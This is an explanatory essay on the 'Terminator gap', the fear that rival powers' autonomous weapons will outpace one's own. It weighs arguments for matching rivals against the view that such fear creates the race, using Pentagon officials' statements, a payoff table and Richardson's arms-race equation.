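# The "Terminator gap": does fear of rivals' autonomous weapons speed up arms races?

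## What a "Terminator gap" is and where the idea comes from

A "Terminator gap" is the belief that a rival power has, or will soon have, autonomous weapons that one's own side lacks. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. The phrase combines the Cold War term "missile gap" with the title of the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. The rivals are mainly the United States, China and Russia. People disagree about whether the belief is true, whether it makes those governments build such weapons faster, and, if it does, whether they end up safer.

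In January 2016, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Washington audience that engineers could already build vehicles that drive, sail or fly themselves (Brookings, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force*, 2016). He said it was harder to decide whether to let such a vehicle attack an enemy, and he called this problem the "terminator conundrum", after the film. He asked what happens when artificial intelligence runs a machine that can kill, and how anyone would know "what's in the vehicle's mind". At this stage he said little about rivals. He was worried that American commanders would be unable to predict what their own weapon would do.

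By August, Selva thought somebody might try to build "a wholly robotic system" that decides for itself whether to use lethal force, according to quotations in the Washington Free Beacon's *No. 2 U.S. Military Officer* (2016). He favoured international rules but expected some to break them, since states and armed groups still pursued chemical weapons despite the ban. Even so, he insisted that the United States would not create weapons "wholly and utterly autonomous of human interaction", as Garamone (2016) reported for the Pentagon's news service. That week, the Washington Examiner's *‘Terminator conundrum’* explained the term as a problem about adversaries who build such weapons. Over seven months, the question had shifted from whether to trust a machine to what to do if the other side builds one first.

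Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who then ran a research programme on the future of warfare, called this fear the "Terminator dilemma" in his slides in *Ground Robotics*. As he describes it, building autonomous weapons looks like a bad idea on legal, ethical and safety grounds, but enemies are unlikely to share those concerns. If the weapons turn out to be decisive, he asks, "can we afford to fall behind?" The slides also quote Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work asking how America would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators".

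Ten years later, the same reasoning has reached official doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes unpublished targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April. The guidance says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This passage is in a chapter about the future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". But Selva had described a line that the United States would not cross even if others did, and the guidance now cites others' progress as a reason the United States might cross it.

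### The older gaps

Since the 1950s, Americans have argued about whether rivals are ahead of them in weapons. The "bomber gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers faster than the United States. The "missile gap" that followed was the same belief about ballistic missiles, which later counts did not support. Stanley Kubrick mocked these fears in his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. With nuclear war about to make the surface uninhabitable, the president's advisers discuss sheltering a few survivors in mine shafts, and they immediately worry that the Soviets may have better mine shafts or more people in them.

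Christopher Mouton, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute with a long history of defence work, thinks the habit has come back with China in the Soviet role. His commentary, RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), lists a "hypersonic missile gap", a "microelectronics gap", an "artificial intelligence gap", a "subversion gap", a "cobalt gap" and an "agility gap". He does not call any of them imaginary, and he accepts that the United States must compete hard where its security is at stake. What he objects to is the failure to sort them: if officials treat every difference as a mortal weakness, they respond to all of them and miss the chance to cooperate on some. The commentary is a short opinion piece and offers no method for telling the gaps that matter from the ones that don't. (The Chinese military has its own vocabulary here. It speaks of "intelligentized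 warfare", meaning war in which AI runs through weapons, command and planning.)

The word "gap" can also mislead. It describes a shortfall in one kind of weapon against one named rival, which makes matching the rival look like the natural remedy, even though a country with fewer bombers than its enemy can still be safe from bombers if its air defences are good. A listener also can't tell from the word whether the speaker has good evidence, has made an honest mistake, or is practising threat inflation, which means presenting a rival's capability or intent as greater than the evidence supports.

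### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Analysts disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, whereas they could agree on what a missile was. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of a shared meaning as a critical problem for the Pentagon's current push to put AI into weapons.

Definitions of autonomous weapons usually start from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, the system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator is watching and could stop. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped but judged the definition otherwise unchanged.

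The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not forbid them, though many people assume it does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it makes most autonomous weapons pass a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. Some are exempt from review, including supervised systems that protect bases and ships against incoming attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase absent from Pentagon policy. American officials who promise a human in the loop are therefore promising more than their own rules require, and a planner in Beijing or Moscow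 may disregard the promise because of that. The rules may also change soon, since Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, that the president had ordered an update.

The directive does not cover sea mines, even one that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship. Such a mine looks autonomous because nobody chooses the particular ship. When his interviewer at Brookings raised smart mines, Selva called them "robotic, but not intelligent", because engineers write the ship's signature into the code, test it, and know what the weapon will do. A homing missile steers itself, but it falls outside the definition because a person has picked the target before launch.

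Israel's Harpy is a loitering drone that searches for its own targets. It circles over an area and attacks radars when it picks up their emissions. Scharre classes it as fully autonomous and says Israel sold it to India, Turkey, South Korea and China, which reportedly copied it. More recent cases involve cameras and cheap processors. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), drawing on reporting by The New York Times, says operators had programmed the drone to fly to the area and its onboard AI reportedly chose the object to strike. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* bases that conclusion on the wreckage, which held an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an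 operator. The inference is reasonable, though the people drawing it are a party to the war. The same article relays a Ukrainian developer's claim that ten small "Terminator" drones had found and attacked Russian soldiers after losing their communications link.

The last example is the robot from the films, which thinks for itself, has its own purposes and can do anything a soldier can. Nobody is known to be building one. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, which is strongly critical of autonomous weapons, describes them as computer-controlled tanks, planes, ships and submarines without self-awareness.

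The film image is not only unrealistic but also misleading about autonomy. According to Scharre's slides, people use that word for three separate things: how much control a human keeps over the machine, how sophisticated the machine is, and what task it performs. A landmine and a toaster, for example, are about equally simple but perform very different tasks. The film robot is at the extreme on all three counts, which suggests that they rise together and that a machine must be very clever before it can kill unsupervised, though the Harpy is not clever at all. Selva's August remarks show how this causes confusion. He said that technologists put a completely autonomous system "a decade or so away", but also that a robotic system able to make a decision about causing harm was already here, though "not terribly good". Both statements can be true because they are about machines of very different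 sophistication. But a listener who hears only the first will think there is time to spare, and one who hears only the second may think that Terminators exist.

In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, and depends on how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. They trace it from a 1916 "electric dog" that followed light and was meant to lead to self-guiding torpedoes, through the Norden bombsight of the Second World War and bombs that steered themselves onto bridges in Vietnam, to the Patriot missile system of the 1980s, which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. They don't count AI that helps commanders find and rank possible targets as a weapon,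 because humans decide whether to pass a target on to weapon operators. They also doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, currently have much to add inside a weapon, because a drone needs narrow software that engineers can test.

Both authors are former Pentagon officials, and Horowitz was in charge of updating the directive, so they are not neutral about whether the existing approach is sound. Their point that autonomy is a matter of degree still holds, and it complicates any talk of a gap. A claim like "China has autonomous weapons and we don't" can rarely be checked without specifying which weapon, how much discretion it has, and what targets it is used against. On Scharre's list, for instance, China had the Harpy, while the United States had cancelled its two experimental counterparts. That was a shortfall in one narrow class of weapon, at a time when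 American forces operated the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which are autonomous weapons under human supervision.

### How rivals affect each other

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up their forces unusually fast, each because of the other. If two countries both buy drones quickly because commercial chips have become cheap, they are not in an arms race, since each would keep buying if the other stopped. The claim that one side's build-up is a response to the other's is known as action and reaction. The alternative is that each side's build-up has causes at home.

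Selva touched on both possibilities in January 2016 while discussing how the Pentagon decides what to buy. He said a rival may be one that "doesn't care what our capabilities are" and builds according to its own idea of what the world should look like. American planners, he said, had for some years based requirements on the capabilities they wanted and given too little attention to the enemy, and the department had now put an assessment of rivals' threats back into the process. Through that assessment, a belief about China or Russia can lead to a new American weapon, even if the belief is wrong.

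A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds. Autonomous weapons can easily create one. Scharre gives two main reasons for taking the human out of the loop: speed and loss of communications. A drone that can choose targets on its own keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. The side that builds it may only want a defence that survives jamming, but its rival sees a weapon it can no longer stop by jamming and cannot know that it will be used only in defence.

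How a government should respond to this depends on which of two models it believes. In the spiral model, hostility grows because each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression, and firmness makes things worse. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from an aggressor who doubts the other side's strength, so restraint makes it more likely. Ordinary evidence often fits both models. If the United States fields a drone swarm and China fields one two years later, a believer in the spiral model sees a frightened reaction. A believer in deterrence sees an ambitious rival that would have built the swarm anyway, and is glad that America built one first. Telling the two apart would require knowing China's intentions or seeing what China does when the United States holds back.

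### Three questions that people run together

Talk of a Terminator gap usually mixes three questions: whether the rival is ahead, whether believing so speeds up one's own programme, and whether the speed-up makes anyone safer. An answer to one does not settle the others. A government can spend heavily because it is wrong about its rival, be right and do nothing, or build quickly for reasons that have little to do with the rival. Even where the gap is real and fear of it has driven the response, the new weapons might deter an attack or might cause an accident. The questions also need different evidence. Intelligence about what the rival has fielded bears on the first, budgets and the timing of decisions on the second, and the history of build-ups, wars and near-misses on the third.

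There are three positions on these questions. The first is that the gap is a real danger and the United States must prepare to close it, because adversaries' use of autonomy is "inevitable", as the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, warned in a 2016 report quoted by the Washington Examiner. The second is that fear of the gap creates the race. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race* cites experts who think that hurrying to build such weapons will make violent conflict more likely and leave no winners. The third, which Scharre himself now holds, is that "arms race" misdescribes what is happening. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget and said the United States and China were in an "adoption competition" over whose military can actually put the technology to use.

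## The case for matching rivals

The case for matching rivals starts from a question Robert Work asked in May 2016, according to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2018). Work asked how the United States would respond if competitors turned to Terminators that could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad", while American machines were still only helping people to decide.

The words "even if they're bad" make the question hard. Work was imagining machines that choose targets worse than people do but still win because the other side is waiting for a person to decide. If a rival's machines chose better than people, any army would want them.

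The argument for building autonomous weapons to match rivals rests on four premises. First, a weapon that acts at machine speed beats one that waits for a person. Second, some rival will build such weapons whatever the United States does. Third, a country that falls behind cannot catch up quickly. Fourth, a country that can match its rival is less likely to have to fight it. If all four are true, a country that holds back risks a loss it cannot undo.

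Work himself planned to pair people with machines under the Third Offset Strategy, rather than have the United States copy the Terminators. According to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he had in mind Iron Man, a man whom a machine makes more powerful. The first two offsets, tactical nuclear weapons and GPS-guided bombs, were also meant to make up for an enemy's strengths without matching it "tank-for-tank". Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reports him saying, at a Washington Post event, that the Pentagon would hand authority to machines only "in things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. A year later Breaking Defense (2017) quoted him ruling out weapons "that decide what target to hit".

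"Matching" can mean keeping up with a rival's military strength or building the same weapon. The case for keeping up is much stronger, but it's easy to mistake it for a case for copying. Work later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that delivered its final report to the President and Congress in March 2021. SGS, a company on whose board he sits, describes the commission's proposals as a broad strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". That is a goal of keeping up, and it does not settle which weapons to build.

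### Speed

Machine speed already decides some engagements, such as those between Patriot or Aegis defences and incoming missiles. Speed also matters in defending computer networks. General Selva told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2017 that machine-to-machine network defence was "an absolute requirement", because opponents could beat slower defenders piece by piece.

Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras (2024) of the US Army War College extend this to war in general. They argue for "empowered military AI", AI that makes lethal decisions independently, because they expect future battles to move so fast that human decision-makers become a bottleneck. They think people in that position will take shortcuts that undermine the AI's contribution, so on this view a human in the loop isn't even a reliable safeguard.

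Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, gives the most recent version of this argument. Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, argues that only AI-enabled defences can stop an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones or hypersonic missiles, and that no human organisation can manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. He discloses holdings in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, so he has a financial interest in the spending he recommends.

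Most of these examples are about defence, and the targets are missiles, drones or malicious software. A navy can accept that it needs an automatic missile shield without accepting that it needs a drone that hunts soldiers. Work also told Joint Force Quarterly (2017) that the aim was to achieve effects on the battlefield faster, and that faster decisions were only part of this. Picking a target in a millisecond makes little difference if the drone then takes twenty minutes to reach it.

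A weapon that makes bad decisions can also be countered without copying it. When a senator asked Selva about the Third Offset, he listed measures including camouflage, concealment, deception and spreading forces out. These work best against an attacker that is easily fooled. A swarm that fires quickly at decoys, for example, soon runs out of ammunition. Selva also reported "significant progress" in using directed energy, such as lasers, to blind or destroy drones, though he said artillery shells and ballistic missiles were much harder targets. Fast machines can also harm their own side. Scharre told Rodriguez that American Patriot air defences hit friendly forces in 2003.

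Jamming has lost more of its effectiveness than any other countermeasure, because a drone with onboard AI depends less on a radio link. Ferguson makes this point too, but he also says that Ukraine defends itself effectively with electronic warfare and with "drone walls", in which thousands of increasingly AI-controlled drones detect and intercept attackers. Such a wall may well contain autonomous weapons, but it counters an enemy swarm without copying it.

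Ferguson's figures mostly show that the United States has too few drones. He reports that Ukraine expects to make ten million this year, while a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027. Scharre said in October 2025 that people were still steering most of the drones at the Ukrainian front by remote control. If the war in Ukraine shows that the American military is obsolete, the reason is at least as much a lack of manufacturing capacity as a lack of autonomy, and a programme to remove human control from weapons would not fix the manufacturing shortfall.

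### Scruples

In August 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told an Army conference that Robert Work might be too optimistic in believing that people and machines together would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall said this might be right, but he didn't know "how long it will be true". Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* reports his example, an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and took aim, then waited for someone to pull the trigger. Kendall said automating that last step "would take nothing".

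He worried more that rivals would have fewer scruples. American forces take care not to kill civilians, which slows their decisions. Software spreads easily, so he expected rivals to have comparable autonomy and to be "much more ruthless" in using it. Rivals who worried less about bystanders would decide sooner, and the United States might be at "a fundamental disadvantage" for as long as it stayed careful. This is a stronger argument than the usual one about a rival's better technology, because American research could not remove the disadvantage.

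The Army's leaders disagreed the same day. Undersecretary Patrick Murphy said the Army would not compromise on protecting people. General David Perkins, who ran training and doctrine, said that an artillery shell is already beyond anyone's control once it leaves the barrel, even if a school bus drives in front of it. The Army therefore works out beforehand where civilians are likely to be and how far the weapon might miss, then writes rules about when to fire. If the Army can take most of its precautions before the battle, they will slow it down less than Kendall feared.

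Perkins's reply works better for a shell aimed at a known place than for a machine that searches for its target. Kendall had mentioned an advanced image-recognition program that mistook a baby with a toothbrush for a boy with a baseball bat, and no rule written in advance covers every mistake like that. A Pentagon spokesman later said that Kendall had never suggested changing American policy. Even so, Kendall's view seems to have hardened. Hill and Gerras quote him as saying "If the human is in the loop, you will lose" when he was Secretary of the Air Force.

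Selva gave the best-known answer in his Senate testimony. Senator Peters of Michigan told him that adversaries often ignored the moral questions Americans weigh, and cited reports of Russian weapons that could use a neural network to identify and engage targets. Selva predicted "a raucous debate" in the Pentagon over whether to take humans out of lethal decisions. He favored keeping them in, "because we take our values to war" and because the laws of war require proportionate and discriminating force. In the transcript, he calls the speed and accuracy that AI could bring to command and control "very compelling". Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* (2017) applies those words to Kendall's argument instead.

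Both men at the hearing also spoke as if Pentagon policy required a human in the loop, which it did not.

Selva's answer doesn't refute Kendall, because Selva grants that scruples may put the United States at a disadvantage and says the country should accept it. That is easy to defend if the disadvantage is modest. If it is large enough to lose a war, the values behind those scruples would be defeated too, and Kendall's supporters can fairly ask how much disadvantage Selva would tolerate. Selva also told the senators that the United States still had to address the technology, and perhaps find the weaknesses in such weapons and exploit them for its own defence.

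### Whether a rival will build them anyway

Hill and Gerras give three reasons why Russia and China will push ahead:

- Both have shrinking working-age populations, and machines could replace the recruits they will not have.
- Their rulers worry about their own armies, and a machine will not join a coup.
- They are afraid that the United States will get there first.

Work had made a similar point about coups and control in 2016. He said "authoritarian regimes" might like autonomous weapons because such weapons would keep the power to act with a handful of leaders.

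The reasons about population and coups would apply even if the United States disbanded its AI programmes. They're plausible, but Hill and Gerras offer no evidence that either has driven a Russian or Chinese decision, and a ruler who distrusts his generals might also distrust a weapon that enemies could hack. But if rivals build partly because they fear American weapons, American restraint could make them less likely to build, which is the starting point of the spiral model. Hill and Gerras write that "simple game theory" shows Russia and China will feel compelled to build for fear of an American lead, but a Chinese professor could use the same argument to say that the United States will feel compelled to build for fear of a Chinese one.

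Ferguson argues that a treaty wouldn't work because software and training data are easy to hide or fake, and no major power would let a rival inspect its best military AI. If he is right, the United States can't rely on a rival's promise of restraint, whatever the rival intends.

Work himself weakened the premise in 2019. In Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*, he said of an unsupervised weapon that picks its own targets: "The weapon doesn't exist!" He added that it might never be technically feasible and that there was no evidence a Western army would use one. He was arguing against a proposed ban, which he thought would also block AI that helps people aim more precisely, and so lead to more deaths among soldiers and civilians. His definition of an autonomous weapon was far narrower than the Pentagon's, which covers Israel's Harpy drone. Still, matching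 such a weapon is less urgent if it remains a distant prospect.

### Catching up

Work said at the Atlantic Council in May 2016 that new capabilities take a long time and that "we don't think we have much time". Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the same worry at Selva's hearing, saying that years or even decades can pass between the first contract for a new technology and its use in the field. If a rival fielded a decisive weapon in the meantime, an American crash programme might not deliver until after the war had ended.

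But the historical example Work chose that day suggests that a country can recover from a late start. Between the world wars, he said, every major army had access to radios and aeroplanes, and only the Germans combined them into Blitzkrieg. Everyone else became "fast followers", and by 1944 "we were out Blitzkrieging the Germans". The United States, however, had an ocean in front of it and four years to learn, while France was defeated in six weeks. Whether a country can catch up depends a good deal on whether it can survive the opening battle, and Taiwan or the Baltic states may not.

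Kendall feared rivals because software spreads easily, but if it does, it also spreads to latecomers, and a gap in software should be among the quickest to close. A lasting lead would then have to come from something else. Ferguson points to factories, combat data for training AI, and the ability to reorganise a military around them. He notes that China has the factories but is short of combat data because it hasn't fought a war since 1979. Scharre similarly told Rodriguez that armies gain most from working out how to use a technology, and less from having it first. This supports starting early with experiments, exercises and production lines much more than it supports fielding a weapon before anyone knows what it is useful for.

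### Deterrence

Work presented all of this as a way to avoid war, which is the most reasonable version of the deterrence model. He described competition with great powers as a route to "comprehensive stability", as Pellerin (2016) reported for the Pentagon in *Work*. He wanted to show rivals some new weapons so that they would think twice, and to hide others in case deterrence failed.

Software is harder to show a rival, however, than tanks and ships, which anyone can count. Scharre pointed out to Rodriguez that nobody knows whose swarming algorithm is better until the swarms fight. A convincing demonstration might also teach the enemy how to beat the weapon. Selva would not describe American autonomy projects to the senators in public because it would expose both the tools and the weaknesses they were meant to exploit. A matching weapon may not deter a rival that cannot see it. Deterrence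 also doesn't require the same kind of weapon, since the United States could threaten to answer a drone swarm with something else. The Third Offset rested on that kind of reasoning.

Rushing to adopt AI can also weaken deterrence. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Pentagon's National Defense University, accepts that forces must adopt AI quickly to keep their deterrence credible, but warns that the same pressure can make institutions less patient with deep evaluation. A race puts pressure on Work's own safeguard, which was slow, conservative testing that continues until people are convinced the machines will do what they expect "reliably and repeatedly".

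Hill and Gerras also argue that building the weapons gives a state bargaining power: "There is no seat at the arms control table without arms." They doubt that arms control can stop these weapons, but they think it could still prevent a costly and unstable race. In 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who favours a ban, gave Breaking Defense a reason to think that building them would make negotiation harder. He said that if small autonomous weapons stay legal, he could not see major powers accepting low limits on how many they may own. He also feared that cheap swarms designed for national armies would spread to terrorists.

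### The choice as a table

An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Suppose the United States loses 20 points if it builds autonomous weapons, whatever its rival does, because of the money spent, accidents and the risk that the weapons spread. If the rival builds them too, the United States loses another 20. If only the rival builds them, the United States loses 100. If neither country builds them, neither loses anything.

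| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **United States builds** | −40 | −20 |
| **United States holds back** | −100 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival builds. The expected loss to the United States is 20 + 20*p* if it builds and 100*p* if it holds back. These are equal when *p* is 25%, so the United States should build if *p* is higher and hold back if it is lower. For example, when *p* is 50%, the expected loss is 30 from building and 50 from holding back. When *p* is 10%, the figures are 22 and 10.

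The break-even probability is the cost of building divided by the difference in harm between facing the rival unarmed and facing it armed (100 − 20 here). The next table changes two assumptions. The last column shows the result if decoys, interceptors and similar defences halve the harm from a gap and nothing else changes.

| Cost of building | Build if *p* is above (gap costs 100) | Build if *p* is above (gap costs 50) |
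|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 20 | 25% | 67% |
| 40 | 50% | never |

Hill and Gerras treat *p* as close to 100%, and most of their case follows from that. If a rival is certain to build, only the left-hand column of the first table matters. Even then, their argument requires the gap to be very harmful, so it depends more on whether good counters exist than its supporters usually allow.

The calculation changes again if an American programme makes a rival one more likely. Suppose it raises the chance to 90%. The average loss from building is then 38, so building is the better choice only if the rival had at least a 38% chance of building anyway. A planner who puts that chance at 30% should build if the rival's decision is independent and hold back if the rival would react this way. People who cite "simple game theory" usually mean that building is right whatever the rival does. That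 can be true only if being the only side with the weapons is better than nobody having them. Some strategists believe it is, but the first table is based on the opposite assumption, and the disagreement can't be settled mathematically.

Both tables also leave out Selva's option, to study the weapons, learn how to defeat them and field them only if that fails. If a latecomer can catch up in time, this provides most of the protection at a fraction of the cost. Hill and Gerras would reply that nobody can know what such weapons can do without seriously trying to build them. They estimate that it would probably take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions, to conclude that the weapons don't work. They offer this as a reason to start, but it is also their estimate of what building would cost if the sceptics are right.

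## The case that fear creates the race

People who favor matching rivals want governments to estimate the chance that a rival will build autonomous weapons and then act on that estimate. People who think fear creates the race reply that acting on the estimate raises that chance. A government's warning about a Terminator gap can be false at first and become true a few years later, because the rival builds the weapons in response.

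Suppose American analysts see a new Chinese drone and can't tell how much of the targeting its software can do alone. They report a range of possibilities, and planners prepare for the worst because they would rather waste money than risk losing a war. The Pentagon speeds up its own programme. Chinese analysts see the budget, the tests and the speeches about beating China, but they can't see that the motive was fear. They make a worst-case estimate of their own, and China speeds up too. When the Americans notice, they take it as proof that their first estimate was correct.

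Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, explained that last step in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and assume their rivals know it too. If a rival then arms in response, they conclude it must be planning aggression, because they believe it has nothing to fear from them. Jervis also thought that observers tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centrally planned than it is. For example, if a Chinese start-up posts a video of a drone swarm to attract customers, officials in Washington might see it as part of an army plan.

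In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Jervis argued that such spirals are worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A Patriot battery is fairly easy to recognise as defensive because it sits near whatever it protects and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft, but a long-range drone that hunts ships could help either to stop an invasion of Taiwan or to carry one out. It is still unclear whether autonomy favours the attacker, but if it makes the first strike decisive, even a state that wants only to defend itself has a reason to strike first.

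Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the American programme, although Germany never built one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that, had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But it also cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose. By then the project had its own money, staff and momentum. Correcting a mistaken belief about a gap may therefore not be enough to stop a programme which that belief helped to start.

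### Why autonomy is easy to misjudge

The software in autonomous weapons is hard to show to a rival and hard for the rival to observe. An analyst can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but AI is "software—not hardware", as CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) puts it, and the line between its civilian and military uses is blurry. Two drones can look identical from above even if only one waits for an operator's approval, and an update could remove that requirement overnight.

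Analysts therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests, research papers, officials' boasts and wreckage. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that advances in AI are easy to fake. A drone that seems to find its own target could be following a rehearsed route, or a hidden pilot could be flying it. An army could also film fifty attempts and release only the one that worked, and a foreign analyst would have no easy way to learn about the others.

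Governments have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide what they can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states sometimes demonstrate a weapon to deter rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953. At other times they benefit from secrecy, because even a proof of concept can bring more competition. The Soviet Union, for example, developed biological weapons in closed cities that most maps did not show. Both displays and silence are therefore weak evidence of whether a rival is ahead or behind.

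Intentions are no easier to read. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper about how the supposed race affects American AI regulation, notes that policy deliberations in Beijing are opaque, so scholars have to infer what the government wants from public messages and successive revisions of its rules. Someone who already expects hostility can easily read it into such indirect evidence.

But uncertainty alone doesn't make people overestimate a rival. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States underestimated Soviet progress before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The spiral argument therefore needs another reason why errors lean towards alarm. One possible reason is the planner's fear of blame. Another is that armed services and weapons companies gain from frightening estimates, though they may also feel pressure to say that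 American technology is the best in the world. Which pressure wins depends on the government and the time, and can't be inferred from the difficulty of counting software.

### What talk of a race can do

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University has argued for most of a decade that talk of an AI race is itself harmful. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. Such talk can make a rival suspicious and make caution at home look like surrender, even if nobody has started to race. An actual race adds an incentive to cut corners on safety and may make conflict more likely.

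They also treat winning as a danger in itself, which the case for matching rivals usually leaves out. A government with an unbeatable robot army would need less cooperation from other countries, and perhaps less from its own soldiers and citizens. Other governments would know this beforehand, so fear might drive them to a desperate attempt to stop a rival that was close to winning.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in his 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He writes that the idea of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and in significant ways remains one. He argues that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he thinks the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is mainly between American companies.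 In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts those companies' pursuit of superintelligence with Beijing's long-term development goals.

He also says that many of the people who promote the race story stand to gain from it through investments and looser regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, finds the story in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. In July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race", as Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* recounts. A Chinese official could cite that title as evidence that America was racing. The promoters' self-interest doesn't show that they are wrong about China, but it is a reason to check their claims more carefully.

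On this view, a mistaken belief that rivals are racing could start a real race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that China is not obviously racing, but warns that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, notes that people keep using an us-versus-them framing because it helps to win government support, but that it also gives China an incentive to join the race.

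If American talk of a race has been loud for years and China still isn't racing, China can't be reacting very strongly to it. Ó hÉigeartaigh could answer that governments react slowly, or that the talk became serious only when official policy adopted it. Both answers are reasonable, but each further year without a Chinese reaction would weaken them. His evidence is also limited to AGI. China's military openly plans for intelligentized warfare, so China could have no interest in racing to AGI and still be rushing to build autonomous drones.

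### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician better known for his work on weather forecasting, described arms races with a pair of equations, one for each side. A version with one extra term, *b*, shows what an overestimate does:

change in own arms = *k*(1 + *b*) × rival's arms − *a* × own arms + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly a side reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constant *g* covers any reasons to arm even if the rival had nothing, such as old grievances, ambitions or pressure from its own arms industry. The new term *b* is the fraction by which a side overestimates its rival's arms, so if *b* is 0.3, it sees 130 drones when its rival has 100.

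Suppose both sides are identical, with *k* = 0.6, *a* = 1 and *g* = 10. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real competition. Both sides stop building when each has *g* / (*a* − *k*(1 + *b*)), because the change is then zero.

| Overestimate *b* | Reaction *k*(1 + *b*) | Level at which both sides rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | about 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 100 |
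| 0.6 | 0.96 | 250 |
| 0.7 | 1.02 | none |

An error of 30% raises the resting level by about 80%, because each side overestimates the other's response as well as its original forces. If both sides start at 25 and begin to see each other as 30% stronger, each adds 4.5 in the first round. Each then sees the other's enlarged force, again 30% too large, and adds another 3.5. The additions keep shrinking, and the build-up levels off near 45. But if the error *b* exceeds about 0.67, or 67%, each side's reaction to the other outweighs the cost that holds it back, and each addition is larger than the last. In reality, something outside the equation would eventually stop the build-up, perhaps bankruptcy, an agreement or a war.

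If only one side overestimates by 30%, it settles at about 33 and the other side at about 30. The accurate side still ends up above the original 25 because it responds to the extra weapons its rival built after overestimating. But its accuracy helps contain the build-up, since the other side would have to overestimate by about 178% before the resting level disappeared. Better Chinese intelligence about American weapons could therefore help limit the build-up even if American fears stayed the same.

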